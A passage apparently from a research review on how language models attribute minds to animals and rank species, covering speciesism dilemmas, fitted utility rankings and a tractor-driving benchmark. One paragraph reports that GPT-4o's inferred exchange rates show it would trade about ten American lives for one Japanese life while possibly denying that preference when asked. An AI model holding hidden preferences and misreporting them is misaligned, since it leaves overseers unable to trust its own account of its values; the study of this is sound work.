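All three models separated animals from technology less sharply than people did. The gap was 4.4 points in people's ratings, compared with 1.4 in Llama's, 2.2 in Gemma 2 2B's and 2.9 in Gemma 2 9B's.

The published averages cover whole categories, so they don't show how the models rank species. A model could match people's average of 6.25 while putting insects above mammals, the reverse of the usual human order. Ratings for the individual questions would not give a ranking either, because each pairs a different animal with a different capacity. The five animal questions are whether fish have free will, cows have intentions, cheetahs experience emotions, insects have minds of their own and reptiles have consciousness. If a model rated the cheetah above the fish, it might attribute more mind to cheetahs, or it might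 find emotions more plausible than free will in any animal.

The questions are also a poor measure of perceived experience, because only the cheetah question clearly concerns feeling. Free will and intentions are closer to agency, and Gray and colleagues found that consciousness loaded almost equally on experience and agency. The Gemma models' low averages are therefore weak evidence that they would deny that animals suffer.

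### The effect of safety training

Kim and colleagues trace the low ratings to safety training, the part of post-training that teaches models to avoid harmful replies. Developers also try to stop models from claiming to be conscious, since such claims can reinforce some users' delusions. The researchers hypothesize that a model trained to deny having a mind becomes less willing to attribute minds to other things.

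To test this, they compared each model with a version in which they had largely removed the effects of safety training. The average rating for animals rose from 4.04 to 5.59, with increases in all three models. Gemma 2 2B's rating almost doubled, from 3.02 to 5.99, while Llama's rose only from 6.23 to 6.63. Ratings of humans' minds did not change significantly.

However, the ratings of technology, chatbots and natural things rose even more. Technology went from 1.88 to 3.66 and chatbots from 2.41 to 4.39, so the altered models' ratings moved closer to people's for animals but further from them for these other things. Safety training seems to lower how much mind these models attribute to non-human things in general, including animals. Alternatively, the altered models might just give higher ratings overall. The ratings of humans stayed steady, which is evidence against that explanation, but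 they started at 7.00 and had less room to rise.

A second comparison fits Kim and colleagues' hypothesis better. When the researchers made the models more inclined to call themselves conscious, the models' average rating for animals rose to 7.54, above the human average. But the researchers acknowledge they have not shown that a model's denial of its own mind causes its low ratings of other minds.

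The three models date from 2024 and are much smaller than those behind today's leading chatbots. The side effects of safety training can also change between versions. Early in the project, suppressing claims of consciousness made models worse at reasoning about what people believe and intend, but this effect weakened in newer releases.

Kim and colleagues warn that models that attribute less mind to animals may also give them less moral standing. Whether they do depends on how much weight the models give to mind, which the questionnaire did not measure.

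### What people do when capacities are equal

People don't give mind a fixed weight either. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) measured that weight in six studies of 2,217 Americans, reported in *Humans first*. In the first study, a human and a chimpanzee have the same fatal disease, and there is only enough medicine to save one. Each has either lower or higher mental capacity. Those with lower capacity communicate only in a rudimentary way, are not self-aware and can't plan for the future. Those with higher capacity have some language, some self-awareness and a basic sense of right and wrong.

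Even the higher-capacity humans were cognitively impaired, which made it more believable that a chimpanzee could equal them. The researchers stressed to participants that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same mental capacities and that everyone involved was equally capable of pain and suffering. They excluded participants who still rated the chimpanzee's capacities at least 5 points out of 100 below the equivalent human's. After this and other checks, 250 participants remained.

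When the human and the chimpanzee both had lower capacity, 77% of participants chose the human, and when both had higher capacity, 78% did. Most of the others said it was equally right to save either. Capacity had some effect, as 86% chose the human when the human was more capable, compared with 66% when the chimpanzee was. Even in the latter case, only 14% chose the chimpanzee.

People gave capacity more weight when comparing two chimpanzees (48% favored the more capable individual) than when comparing two humans (32%). Caviola and colleagues (2022) suggest that this difference can itself count as speciesist, since people apply the standard more readily to animals than to one another.

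The preference for humans weakened in another study with more extreme capacities, in which 253 people considered cases where technology had raised some chimpanzees' capacities to the human level or beyond. When the human and the chimpanzee were equally capable, 70% chose the human. When the chimpanzee was more capable, 53% chose the human, which is not significantly more than half, and 29% chose the chimpanzee. A large enough difference in capacity can therefore outweigh species for a substantial minority.

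Some philosophers argue that because humans typically have advanced minds, every human has a high moral status, including those whose minds are not advanced. To test whether people reason this way, the researchers invented extraterrestrials whose species typically had either advanced or basic mental capacities. Averaged over four dilemmas, 55% of participants put humans ahead of the typically advanced extraterrestrials and 60% put them ahead of the typically basic ones, a difference that was not significant. But 85% put humans ahead of monkeys. What is typical of a species evidently made little difference, and participants had some reason for ranking monkeys below humans besides monkeys not being human.

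### The same dilemmas given to models

In the 2025 version of their paper, Jotautaitė and colleagues gave the chimpanzee dilemmas to seven models from 2024 or 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. In the table, 1 means definitely save the human, 4 means it is equally right to save either, and 7 means definitely save the chimpanzee.

| Average answer, 1 to 7 | People | Seven models | Lowest and highest model |
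|---|---|---|---|
| Both have lower capacity | 2.08 | 4.00 | 4.00 and 4.00 |
| Both have higher capacity | 2.05 | 4.00 | 4.00 and 4.00 |
| The human is more capable | 1.72 | 1.57 | 1.00 and 4.00 |
| The chimpanzee is more capable | 2.65 | 5.73 | 4.00 and 7.00 |

(The human averages come from the original study, because the appendix on the models swaps two of them.)

When capacities were equal, every model gave the neutral answer, 4, in all 50 repetitions. When the chimpanzee was more capable, five of the seven models favored it, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick remained neutral. Changing which of the two was more capable moved the average answer by 4.2 points for models but only 0.9 points for people.

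Giving more weight to capacity does not always make models more egalitarian. When asked to choose between two humans of different capacity, 67% of people said it was equally right to save either, but all the models except Llama 4 Maverick favored the more capable one, most of them strongly. So a model that treats a capable chimpanzee as well as a capable human may treat a cognitively disabled human worse than most people would.

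Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models give weight to cognitive capacity rather than to species as such. DeepSeek-R1 fits this reading perfectly, because it gave the most extreme answer in favor of whichever individual was more capable. But species still had some influence on five of the seven models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly favored a more capable human over a chimpanzee (1.72) but was neutral when the chimpanzee was more capable (4.00). GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Qwen3 also favored the more capable human more strongly than the more capable chimpanzee, but the difference was smaller.

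Llama 4 Maverick gave the neutral answer, 4, to all six dilemmas, including those between members of the same species. It may give every individual equal weight, or it may avoid choosing between lives when a neutral answer is available.

The models' neutrality at equal capacity may also partly reflect who is choosing. People seem to prefer humans partly out of loyalty to their own species. Caviola and colleagues (2022) asked whether a rescuer with food for only one group should feed humans or chimpanzees of comparable abilities. For a human rescuer, 79% of participants chose the humans, but for a chimpanzee rescuer, 60% chose the chimpanzees. In a later study, an extraterrestrial had to choose between a human and a member of another extraterrestrial species, both with advanced minds, and 72% of participants said the rescuer should flip a coin.

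A language model is neither a human nor a chimpanzee, so its neutrality may resemble what people recommend to an outsider. The parallel is loose, because people put humans ahead of monkeys more often than they put humans ahead of extraterrestrials. Asking people what an outsider should do about a human and an equally capable chimpanzee would give a closer comparison.

### One human or a hundred dogs

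The sinking-boat dilemmas give very different results for the same seven models. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) designed them for *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, which compared 207 children aged 5 to 9 with 222 adults. The dilemmas include no information about mental capacity.

The researchers turned each respondent's choices into a score for how strongly they favored humans. A choice counts for log₂(2x) points, where x is the larger number of individuals in the dilemma. Saving one human over 100 dogs thus counts for more than saving one human over 10 dogs, but not ten times more. Someone who always saves the single human, whether the other boat holds 1, 2, 10 or 100 dogs, gets the maximum:

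log₂(2) + log₂(4) + log₂(20) + log₂(200) = 1 + 2 + 4.32 + 7.64 = 14.96

Saving several humans over one dog adds nothing to this total, because someone who valued dogs and humans equally would do the same. That person would score 0, and someone who always put dogs first would score −14.96.

Jotautaitė and colleagues also asked the models to rate the six statements of the Speciesism Scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A higher average means stronger speciesist attitudes. One statement is that chimpanzees should have basic legal rights, so agreeing with it lowers the average.

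| | Speciesism Scale, 1 to 7 | Humans over dogs, −14.96 to 14.96 | Humans over pigs, −14.96 to 14.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | not reported | 0.24 | 4.58 |
| Adults | 3.64 | 9.89 | 12.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.84 | 14.46 | 14.96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.12 | 14.35 | 14.96 |
| GPT-4o | 2.38 | 14.96 | 14.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.47 | 14.96 | 14.96 |
| Qwen3 | 2.49 | 13.41 | 14.31 |
| Grok 3 | 2.49 | 14.96 | 14.96 |
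| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.30 | 14.96 | 14.96 |

(The adults' result on the Speciesism Scale comes from a separate sample of 1,122 Americans.)

Every model favored humans over dogs and pigs more strongly than the average adult did, and far more strongly than the average child. In the survey, 61% of the adults saved one human over 100 dogs, while 71% of the children saved the dogs. Four models got the maximum score for dogs and six got it for pigs, meaning they saved the single human every time.

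Scores this close to the maximum can't show how strongly the models prefer humans. A model that valued one human as much as 101 dogs would score the same as one that would let any number of dogs drown to save one human. The maximum also hides differences between animals. Adults favored humans over pigs by 2.4 points more than over dogs, but most models scored at or too near the maximum to show such a difference.

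On the Speciesism Scale, by contrast, all seven models scored below the human average, although Llama 4 Maverick came close. DeepSeek-R1 had the least speciesist score but still saved one human over 100 pigs every time. The scale predicts such choices better in people. Caviola and colleagues (2022) found that people with higher scores more strongly preferred the human over the chimpanzee. The scale's statements concern general rights and uses of animals, and a model can reject them and still put humans first in an emergency.

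Differences in perceived mind don't explain why children and adults chose so differently. In Wilks and colleagues' study, both groups gave similar ratings of how smart humans, dogs and pigs are, and of how much they can feel pain, sadness and fear. Among both children and adults, those who saw a larger gap in intelligence between humans and animals favored humans more, but a larger perceived gap in sentience had no significant effect.

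Children who were regularly around dogs also averaged −2.26, slightly favoring dogs over humans, compared with 2.40 for other children. Adults who were regularly around dogs averaged 9.10, compared with 11.83 for other adults. A smaller follow-up study found no significant difference among children or adults, and families that already care more about dogs may be more likely to have a dog.

### Whether models weigh capacity or follow the wording

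The results of the boat and disease dilemmas seem to conflict, since the same models were neutral between a human and an equally capable chimpanzee but put one human ahead of 100 dogs. The capacity reading of Jotautaitė and colleagues could reconcile them. When a dilemma doesn't mention capacity, a model may favor the humans because it treats them as having much more capacity than the dogs.

Capacity could explain the boat dilemmas only if it carried enormous weight, because favoring a human over one less capable dog doesn't require letting 100 dogs drown to save that human. A model could rank any being above some level of capacity ahead of any number below it, but the disease dilemmas didn't test this because they always compared one individual with one other. Jotautaitė and colleagues also mention reasons other than capacity, such as humans' longer lives, their dependents and their future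 contributions to others. Any of these could favor the human in the boat dilemmas even if species doesn't matter in itself.

The researchers' own main doubt is about the wording of the disease dilemmas, which describe mental capacity in detail and stress when it is equal. This may have prompted the models to treat it as the deciding factor. If so, they might have given just as much weight to some other trait that the text emphasized, even a morally irrelevant one.

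People who read similar wording did not become neutral. *Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) made capacity especially prominent with a story in which magical snow had made some humans and monkeys smarter and others less smart. Colored pictures showed which were smarter and which were less smart, and participants had to pass comprehension checks. The researchers scored saving the person as −1, "can't decide" as 0 and saving the monkey as 1.

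| Average choice of adults, −1 to 1 | United States | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Smart person or less smart monkey | −0.77 | −0.71 |
| Smart person or equally smart monkey | −0.62 | −0.60 |
| Less smart person or equally less smart monkey | −0.58 | −0.56 |
| Less smart person or smart monkey | −0.16 | −0.16 |

Adults in both countries clearly favored the person over an equally smart animal. Emphasizing capacity is therefore not enough to make human respondents disregard species, and the wording probably wouldn't make just any reader as neutral as the models. But models may be more easily influenced by emphasis than people are, which an experiment on people can't rule out.

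Adults in this study also responded more to capacity than adults in the chimpanzee study. Changing which individual was smarter moved their average choice by 28% to 31% of the scale's width, compared with 16% in the earlier study and 69% in the models. The stronger emphasis might explain why people responded more, which would support the worry about wording. But the newer study also used monkeys instead of chimpanzees, described a larger difference in capacity and offered only three answers.

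The models' answers don't match those of children either. American children aged 6 to 10 were close to neutral between a person and an equally smart monkey, as the models were between a person and an equally smart chimpanzee. But unlike most of the models, the children had no significant preference for the smarter of two people or the smarter of two monkeys. In the boat dilemmas, children also valued dogs and pigs much more than the models did.

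The boat dilemmas provide some evidence against the simplest version of the worry, in which models follow whatever the text makes prominent. The numbers were just as prominent as the species, yet the models almost always saved the single human, however many animals were on the other boat. But models may have learned separate responses to the boat and disease dilemmas. The disease dilemmas resemble a well-known philosophical argument against speciesism, which compares animals with humans of similar mental capacity, and models have probably read many versions of it. A choice between people and dogs on sinking boats sounds more like a practical emergency, in which most writers would put people first.

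Jotautaitė and colleagues propose varying which trait the dilemmas emphasize, including traits that clearly don't matter morally. If models also favored the taller of two otherwise equal individuals, their apparent concern for capacity would mostly reflect the wording. If they were neutral about height but not about capacity, that would be much stronger evidence that they give weight to capacity. It would also be useful to describe the capacities of the humans and dogs in the boats and see whether models still save one human over 100 dogs when the dogs are more capable.

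Neither test would show how much weight models give to feeling. The disease dilemmas hold the capacity for pain and suffering equal and mostly vary agency, along with complex emotions such as grief and guilt. A model might, as people do, weigh agency heavily when choosing whom to save but give more weight to feeling when judging how badly farmers treat hens.

It is also unclear whether capacity explains how models rank one animal species against another. If it did, a model that considered dogs and pigs about equally capable should value them about equally. The models were nearly neutral between a dog and a pig on sinking boats, which fits this explanation, but they were more willing to write approvingly about killing pigs than about killing dogs, which does not. None of the models in the dilemmas answered the questionnaire that Kim and colleagues used, so these results can't show whether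 perceived mind accounts for the difference.

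## Species rankings from forced choices and from agents' actions

The boat and medicine dilemmas compare humans with only a few kinds of animal. To rank dozens of species, researchers ask a model to make thousands of choices between two outcomes, then fit a scale to its answers. These rankings put humans at the top and cockroaches near the bottom, as people do. But they may not predict how a model acts. In one test, promising models an outcome they preferred did not improve their work. In another, models driving simulated tractors spared farm animals more often than wild ones, although models often justify killing farm animals in writing.

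### Turning choices into utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The models had to answer only "A" or "B" to show which state of the world they would prefer. The researchers repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, because a model with no clear preference may keep choosing the same letter. For example, GPT-4o chose "A" whether $3,000 or a car was listed first. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000, and the car when the amount was $1,000. Averaging over both orders counts the choice between $3,000 and the car as a tie.

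The next step is to find a utility for each outcome, a number for how much the model prefers it. Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, which assumes that an outcome's utility varies somewhat from one choice to the next. Outcome i has a mean utility μᵢ and a variance σᵢ², and the chance of choosing i over j is:

P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) ÷ √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between the two means into a probability. Suppose saving a dog has a mean utility of 1 and saving a pig 0.5, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should then save the dog Φ(0.5) = 69% of the time. With the same means but variances of 2, the figure would drop to Φ(0.25) = 60%. A computer searches for the means and variances that best fit all the observed choices, and the order of the means gives the ranking.

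Only the gaps between utilities matter in this formula, because adding 10 to every mean would leave every probability the same. A utility of zero therefore doesn't mean that an outcome is worthless, and an outcome with a utility of 2 isn't twice as good as one with a utility of 1. So comparing a model's utilities directly with people's 0-to-100 ratings can't test level agreement.

A ranking also makes sense only if the choices are reasonably consistent. If a model prefers dogs to pigs, pigs to chickens, and chickens to dogs, no order of the three fits its choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that such cycles became rarer as models became more capable, and made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models.

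### From utilities to exchange rates

To compare how much a model values different things, Mazeika and colleagues also varied their number. They fitted a curve for each kind of thing, with its own values of a and b:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Utility grows with the logarithm of N, so each doubling of N adds the same amount. Saving two dogs instead of one adds as much utility as saving 200 instead of 100.

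Two such curves imply an exchange rate. In an invented example, the utility of saving N dogs is ln N + 0.5 and that of saving N chickens is 0.8 ln N − 1. Saving one dog then has a utility of 0.5. Saving N chickens has the same utility when 0.8 ln N − 1 = 0.5, which gives ln N = 1.875 and N ≈ 6.5. One dog is therefore worth about 6.5 chickens.

That rate applies only to one dog. Ten dogs would be worth about 116 chickens, or 11.6 per dog, because the two curves have different slopes. Starting from one chicken gives 0.22 dogs, or about 4.5 chickens per dog. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions to get a single rate, but a single rate can hold for any number of animals only if the slopes are equal.

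Some surveys ask people directly how many animals equal one human, whereas this method infers the rate from many separate choices. The inferred rate can differ from the stated one. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and note that it may deny any such preference when asked outright. They say researchers can compare animal species this way and suggest goats as a possible common unit, but the exchange rates they discuss are for people and AI systems.

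### The species at the top and bottom

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) applied the same method to animals. They asked seven models to choose between outcomes from a set of 156, such as saving 60 giant pandas or one cockroach from dying. The table lists the three outcomes with the highest utility and the three with the lowest, with the most extreme first in each group.

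| Model | Highest utility | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60 humans, 60 giraffes, 1 human | 1 jellyfish, 1 cockroach, 1 tarantula |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60 humans, 2 humans, 60 African elephants | 1 tarantula, 1 cockroach, 1 jellyfish |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60 humans, 60 giant pandas, 60 African elephants | 1 king cobra, 1 Komodo dragon, 1 cockroach |
| GLM-5.1 | 60 humans, 60 rhinoceroses, 60 orcas | 1 artificial intelligence, 1 cockroach, 2 tarantulas |
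| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 60 humans, 2 humans, 1 human | 1 cockroach, 1 artificial intelligence, 1 jellyfish |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 60 humans, 2 humans, 60 orcas | 1 cockroach, 1 jellyfish, 1 tarantula |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 60 humans, 2 humans, 1 human | 1 cockroach, 2 cockroaches, 60 cockroaches |

All seven models rank cockroaches among their lowest three options, matching surveys in which people rated the cockroach's capacity for emotion lowest. The animals ranked nearest to humans at the top are all large, famous wild mammals. Dogs and cats are not among them, although people and models usually favor dogs and cats in other tests. Pandas and rhinoceroses are also rare, so a model may prefer saving 60 of them partly to protect the species. That preference would then be weak evidence of the moral status the model gives each animal.

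GPT-5.4 mini ranked a king cobra and a Komodo dragon lower than a cockroach. People usually care more about reptiles than about insects, but they also give less moral status to animals they consider harmful. Both of these reptiles can kill people, so danger to humans is a plausible reason for their low rank.

The models' lists also differ on whether one human ranks above any number of animals. MiMo V2.5 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus ranked one human above every option involving other animals, much as older models did in the boat dilemmas, but DeepSeek V3.2 ranked 60 giraffes above one human. The other four lists don't give a rank for one human.

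Zhou and Ackerman tested the fitted utilities on 5% of the pairs, which they had held back. For animals, the utilities correctly predicted 93.7% of the models' choices on average, ranging from 91.6% to 95.9% across the seven models. Guessing would get 50%. But many of these choices are probably easy to predict, because the options differ greatly in species, number or both. The utilities could be this accurate even if a model chose erratically between a dog and a pig.

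Exchange rates calculated from such utilities can be very unstable. In Qwen3.6 Plus, saving one cockroach had a utility of −2.49, two cockroaches −2.13 and 60 cockroaches −1.94, while saving one human had a utility of 2.15. Extending a logarithmic curve through the figures for one and 60 cockroaches makes one human worth about 10¹⁵ cockroaches. Fitting the curve to all three figures gives nearly 10¹⁸. Neither estimate is reliable, because the model never chose between a human and more than 60 cockroaches. The utilities clearly rank a human above a cockroach, but the exchange rate depends almost entirely on the assumed curve.

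### Whether preferred outcomes improve a model's work

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models write better when a highly ranked outcome is at stake, as they might if their rankings reflected preferences. The models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on what caused an incident, and translations from Chinese. Each model was told that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its text won. In one version of the prompt, that outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. Three other models then compared the two texts without being told which outcome each was written for.

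The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance. This figure combines outcomes about animals with outcomes about religions, nationalities and government policies. Larger utility gaps did not lead to significantly more wins.

The models were capable of writing better texts, and the judges could detect the improvement. When Zhou and Ackerman urged models to make a strong effort, the resulting texts won 76.8% of comparisons. When they told models that winning would fund something harmful, the texts won only 40.5% of comparisons against texts written with no stated outcome. Models therefore responded to some consequences in the prompt, but not to the differences measured by their own rankings.

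This is good evidence that the rankings don't work as incentives for writing, but weaker evidence about decisions in which an animal's life is directly at stake. A person who would save a dog before a chicken might translate a page equally well for either cause. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier work by Slama and colleagues, in which models' donation advice matched their preferences. A species ranking could likewise affect a model's recommendations without affecting how well it writes.

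### How the ranking shifts with the task

When models choose between species, they are usually writing something for a user. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also without a writing task. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words) before choosing. The 50 outcomes covered six subjects, including animals, with outcomes such as saving 100 cats, 100 dogs, 100 bees or 100 elephants. Using 100 of each keeps differences in number from affecting how the species rank.

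For each model, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the orders of the animals in every pair of contexts.

| Model | Average correlation between contexts | Correlation for the least similar pair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Average of the models | 0.92 | 0.83 |

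The order of the animals is fairly stable in some models and noticeably less stable in others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most capable of the five models, yet its order changed with context, so capability does not guarantee a fixed order. A test that uses only one context could misrepresent how closely Claude or Qwen agrees with people.

Between contexts, animals' ranks among all 50 outcomes changed more than their order relative to one another. A model can keep preferring elephants to bees, for example, while changing how much it values either against money or human life. On average, an animal outcome moved 3.1 places, more than outcomes about any other subject. Even in Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked the animals in almost the same order every time, 29% of the changes in their overall rank were statistically significant.

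Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates shifted between contexts. For the typical pair of outcomes, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest. Each rate is the ratio of two outcomes' utilities, measured from a zero point that the researchers set at "no change". For example, if saving 100 dogs had a utility of 2 and saving 100 bees a utility of 1 in a school essay, but 2.4 and 0.5 in a Reddit post, the rate would rise from 2 to 4.8, a 2.4-fold shift. That shift wouldn't show how many more bees the model would trade for a dog, because measuring that would require choices involving different numbers of each animal.

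The figure of 2.47 also covers every subject, from nuclear war to debts. Relative to receiving $1 million, the value of the animal outcomes typically shifted only 1.58-fold, compared with 1.84-fold for human lives. Some of the larger shifts between other outcomes may occur because ratios are extremely sensitive when the divisor is a utility close to zero. Even so, a single exchange rate describes a model's values poorly unless it is reported with the context that produced it.

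### Paying fuel to spare an animal

A more direct test is to put an animal in a model's way during another task. In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a farming game in which each controlled two tractors collecting corn. The model picks which corn to collect, and the tractor drives itself there. When something blocks the route, the tractor stops and a prompt names the obstacle, such as a pig. The model can then drive over it without penalty, go around it, which usually uses 2 units of fuel, or take a much longer route that avoids the pasture.

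The pasture also contained rocks and hay bales. Hitting a rock damaged the tractor and used up 10 units of fuel. Every model avoided at least 99% of the rocks, so they evidently interpreted the choices correctly. Driving over hay or an animal carried no penalty, so comparing the two shows whether a model uses fuel to protect animals in particular or just to avoid obstacles.

One version of the instructions listed crops, teamwork and morality as the scoring criteria for the model's team, without defining morality. The other left morality out. Neither mentioned animals. Each model played 30 rounds with each version, and the table shows how often it drove on.

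| Model | Animals, morality mentioned | Animals, morality not mentioned | Hay bales, morality mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% | 95% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | not comparable | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
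| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 92.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99% |

(Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 99% of animals when the instructions didn't mention morality, but its reasoning was effectively off in that run.)

When the instructions mentioned morality, models drove over between 0.4% and 98.8% of the animals, depending on the model. Six models ran over hay much more often than animals, so they were giving something up to spare the animals. For Mistral Small 3.2, the difference was only about 11 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided almost everything, and GPT-4o mini drove over almost everything except rocks.

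Leaving morality out of the instructions made even the most careful models run over most of the animals. In its reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 described a pig as a living creature that a moral agent would avoid harming when the instructions mentioned morality, but as "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free" when they didn't. Mentioning morality had little effect on the two models that can't reason before answering. When Brazilek and colleagues turned off reasoning in Claude Haiku 4.5, it drove over 94.3% of animals even though the instructions mentioned morality.

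Smaller changes to the instructions also had large effects. Removing a short section on how to drive the tractor, which never mentioned animals, reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from about 39% to 4% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 18% to 3%. The same model could therefore show a very different level of concern under a different prompt.

Sparing an animal was only a slight disadvantage in this game, because the tractors never ran out of fuel. GPT-5.6 Terra ran over the fewest animals and still brought in the most of its own corn. The amount of fuel needed to go around an animal did affect some models. Claude Sonnet 5 ran over 17% of animals at the lowest amount tested and 39% at 8 units.

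The most fuel a model will give up to spare each animal could provide exchange rates between species based on what models do. For example, if a model would give up at most 6 units of fuel to spare a pig but only 3 to spare a boar, it would value the pig twice as highly, measured in fuel. The published results on how much fuel models give up combine all the animals, so they don't provide such rates.

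### Wild animals and farm animals

The pasture held nine farm animals and nine wild ones. In Brazilek and colleagues' example layout, the farm animals are three pigs, two geese, a chicken, a cow, a sheep and a duck. The wild ones are three boars, two wild geese, a mouse, a squirrel, a rabbit and an opossum.

When the instructions mentioned morality, all nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. If each model were equally likely to favor either group, all nine would favor the same group only about four times in a thousand. Models still drove over wild animals more often when the researchers reran them with the shorter instructions.

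The agreement among the nine models is weaker evidence than it seems, because some models made almost the same decision every time. GPT-5.6 Terra ran over only three animals in 712 encounters, and GPT-4o mini spared only two in 164. One or two different decisions could have reversed the gap in either model. The nine models also probably learned from much of the same text, so their results aren't independent. The results for models that both spared and killed many animals are more informative.

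The two groups also differ in ways other than wildness, such as size (a cow is much larger than a mouse). In the example, seven of the nine wild animals are mammals, while four of the nine farm animals are birds, to which people attribute less mind than to mammals. Models favored the farm animals, although the wild group should have had the advantage if perceived mind were the main influence.

### Why boars fare worse than pigs

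Pigs and boars make a better comparison because, like dogs and wolves, they differ in their relation to people but probably have similar capacities to feel and think. People bred domestic pigs from wild boar, so their bodies are also similar. Yet every model drove over boars more often than pigs.

The models could still hold different beliefs about the minds of pigs and boars, but Brazilek and colleagues didn't ask about them. If perceived mind explains the gap, models should attribute more mind to pigs than to boars. Research on humans gives some reason to expect the opposite, since people tend to see less mind in animals used for food. Asking the same models to rate both animals' capacity to suffer would test this more directly.

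Brazilek and colleagues favor ownership as an explanation. The instructions say that the model is driving on its family's farm, so it may assume that the pigs belong to the family and the boars don't. Killing a pig would then cost the farm money. This also fits the other species, since farms own cows and sheep but not squirrels. However, the models never gave this reason in the short messages they could send to the other driver. Concern for property also can't explain everything the models did, because most flattened nearly all the hay, which presumably belongs to the farm too.

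Familiarity explains less. Pigs may be more familiar than boars, at least in text about farms, but GPT-5 mini's 25 kills included five mice and five rabbits, which are familiar too. Familiarity also doesn't easily explain why boars and wild geese made up 16 of the 25 animals Claude Haiku 4.5 killed, when they are only five of the 18 animals in the example layout. A wild goose is hardly more obscure than a farm goose, so the word "wild" may have mattered more than familiarity, but the published figures don't compare the two kinds of goose directly.

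Danger could contribute to the result for boars, which can injure people and damage crops, but it explains the results for squirrels and wild geese much less well. More broadly, models may treat wild animals on a farm as pests. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, since mice and opossums eat crops or feed. People similarly accept killing rats more readily than pigs for pest control, but not for food.

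A model may also predict that a wild animal will get out of the way. GPT-5.6 Terra drove over only three animals, all boars, and described one as "harmless" and another as "safe to pass per briefing". According to the instructions, driving over things is harmless to the tractor, and Terra chose to drive over the boar. These messages could result from misreading the instructions as easily as from ranking boars low.

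Ownership and pest status are the most plausible of these explanations because they apply to most of the animals, but the experiment can't separate them. A new version could describe some pigs as ownerless strays and some boars as the family's tame animals. If models then spared the tame boars more often than the stray pigs, ownership or tameness would matter more than the name of the animal. Telling the model that the boars had been eating the corn would test the effect of pest status.

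### Farm animals in text and on the tractor

Brazilek and colleagues contrast their result with Jotautaitė and colleagues' finding that models justify harm to farmed animals more readily than harm to non-farmed ones. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the non-farmed animals in the writing test were cats, dogs and dolphins, none of which appeared in the pasture. A model that consistently ranks dogs above pigs and pigs above boars could produce both results.

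A closer contrast is with the conversations that Luong and colleagues graded, in which models maintained concern for wild animals better than for farmed ones. But the wild animals were also different species from the farmed ones, and many of the conversations about farmed animals concerned food. When a user wants to cook pork, the pig's death is part of the request. In the tractor scenario, killing the pig saves only a little fuel and may lose the farm a valuable animal. A model that assumes pigs exist for people's use could therefore help a user cook pork and still steer the tractor around a live pig.

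How the models rank against each other also depends on the kind of test. Of the four models that took both HarvestBench and the travel-booking test mentioned earlier, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at avoiding harm when booking trips but the worst in HarvestBench's tractor task. The travel test measures whether a model detects that an outing harms animals when nobody mentions the harm, while the tractor prompt names the animal and states what must be given up to spare it.

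The main gap in the comparison with people is that nobody has reported how humans play the same game. A human driver told to bring in the harvest might also protect the farm's pigs before a boar, for the same reasons or for others. Without those results, HarvestBench can show how models treat different animals when saving them means giving something up, but not whether people would treat them the same way.

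## What text supplies in place of contact, sight and appetite

A language model has never lived with a dog, run from a wasp or eaten pork. But people who have done these things wrote much of the text it learned from, and their affection, fear and appetite affect what they write. A model can therefore reproduce the effect of these feelings on how people rank animals without having the feelings, much as someone with no sense of taste could learn from restaurant reviews which dishes people prefer.

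A language model may learn the human ranking directly, from the many sentences that treat dogs as more important than pigs. Or it may learn what people think of each species, such as how dangerous or intelligent it is, and combine these beliefs much as people do. Only the second would amount to driver agreement.

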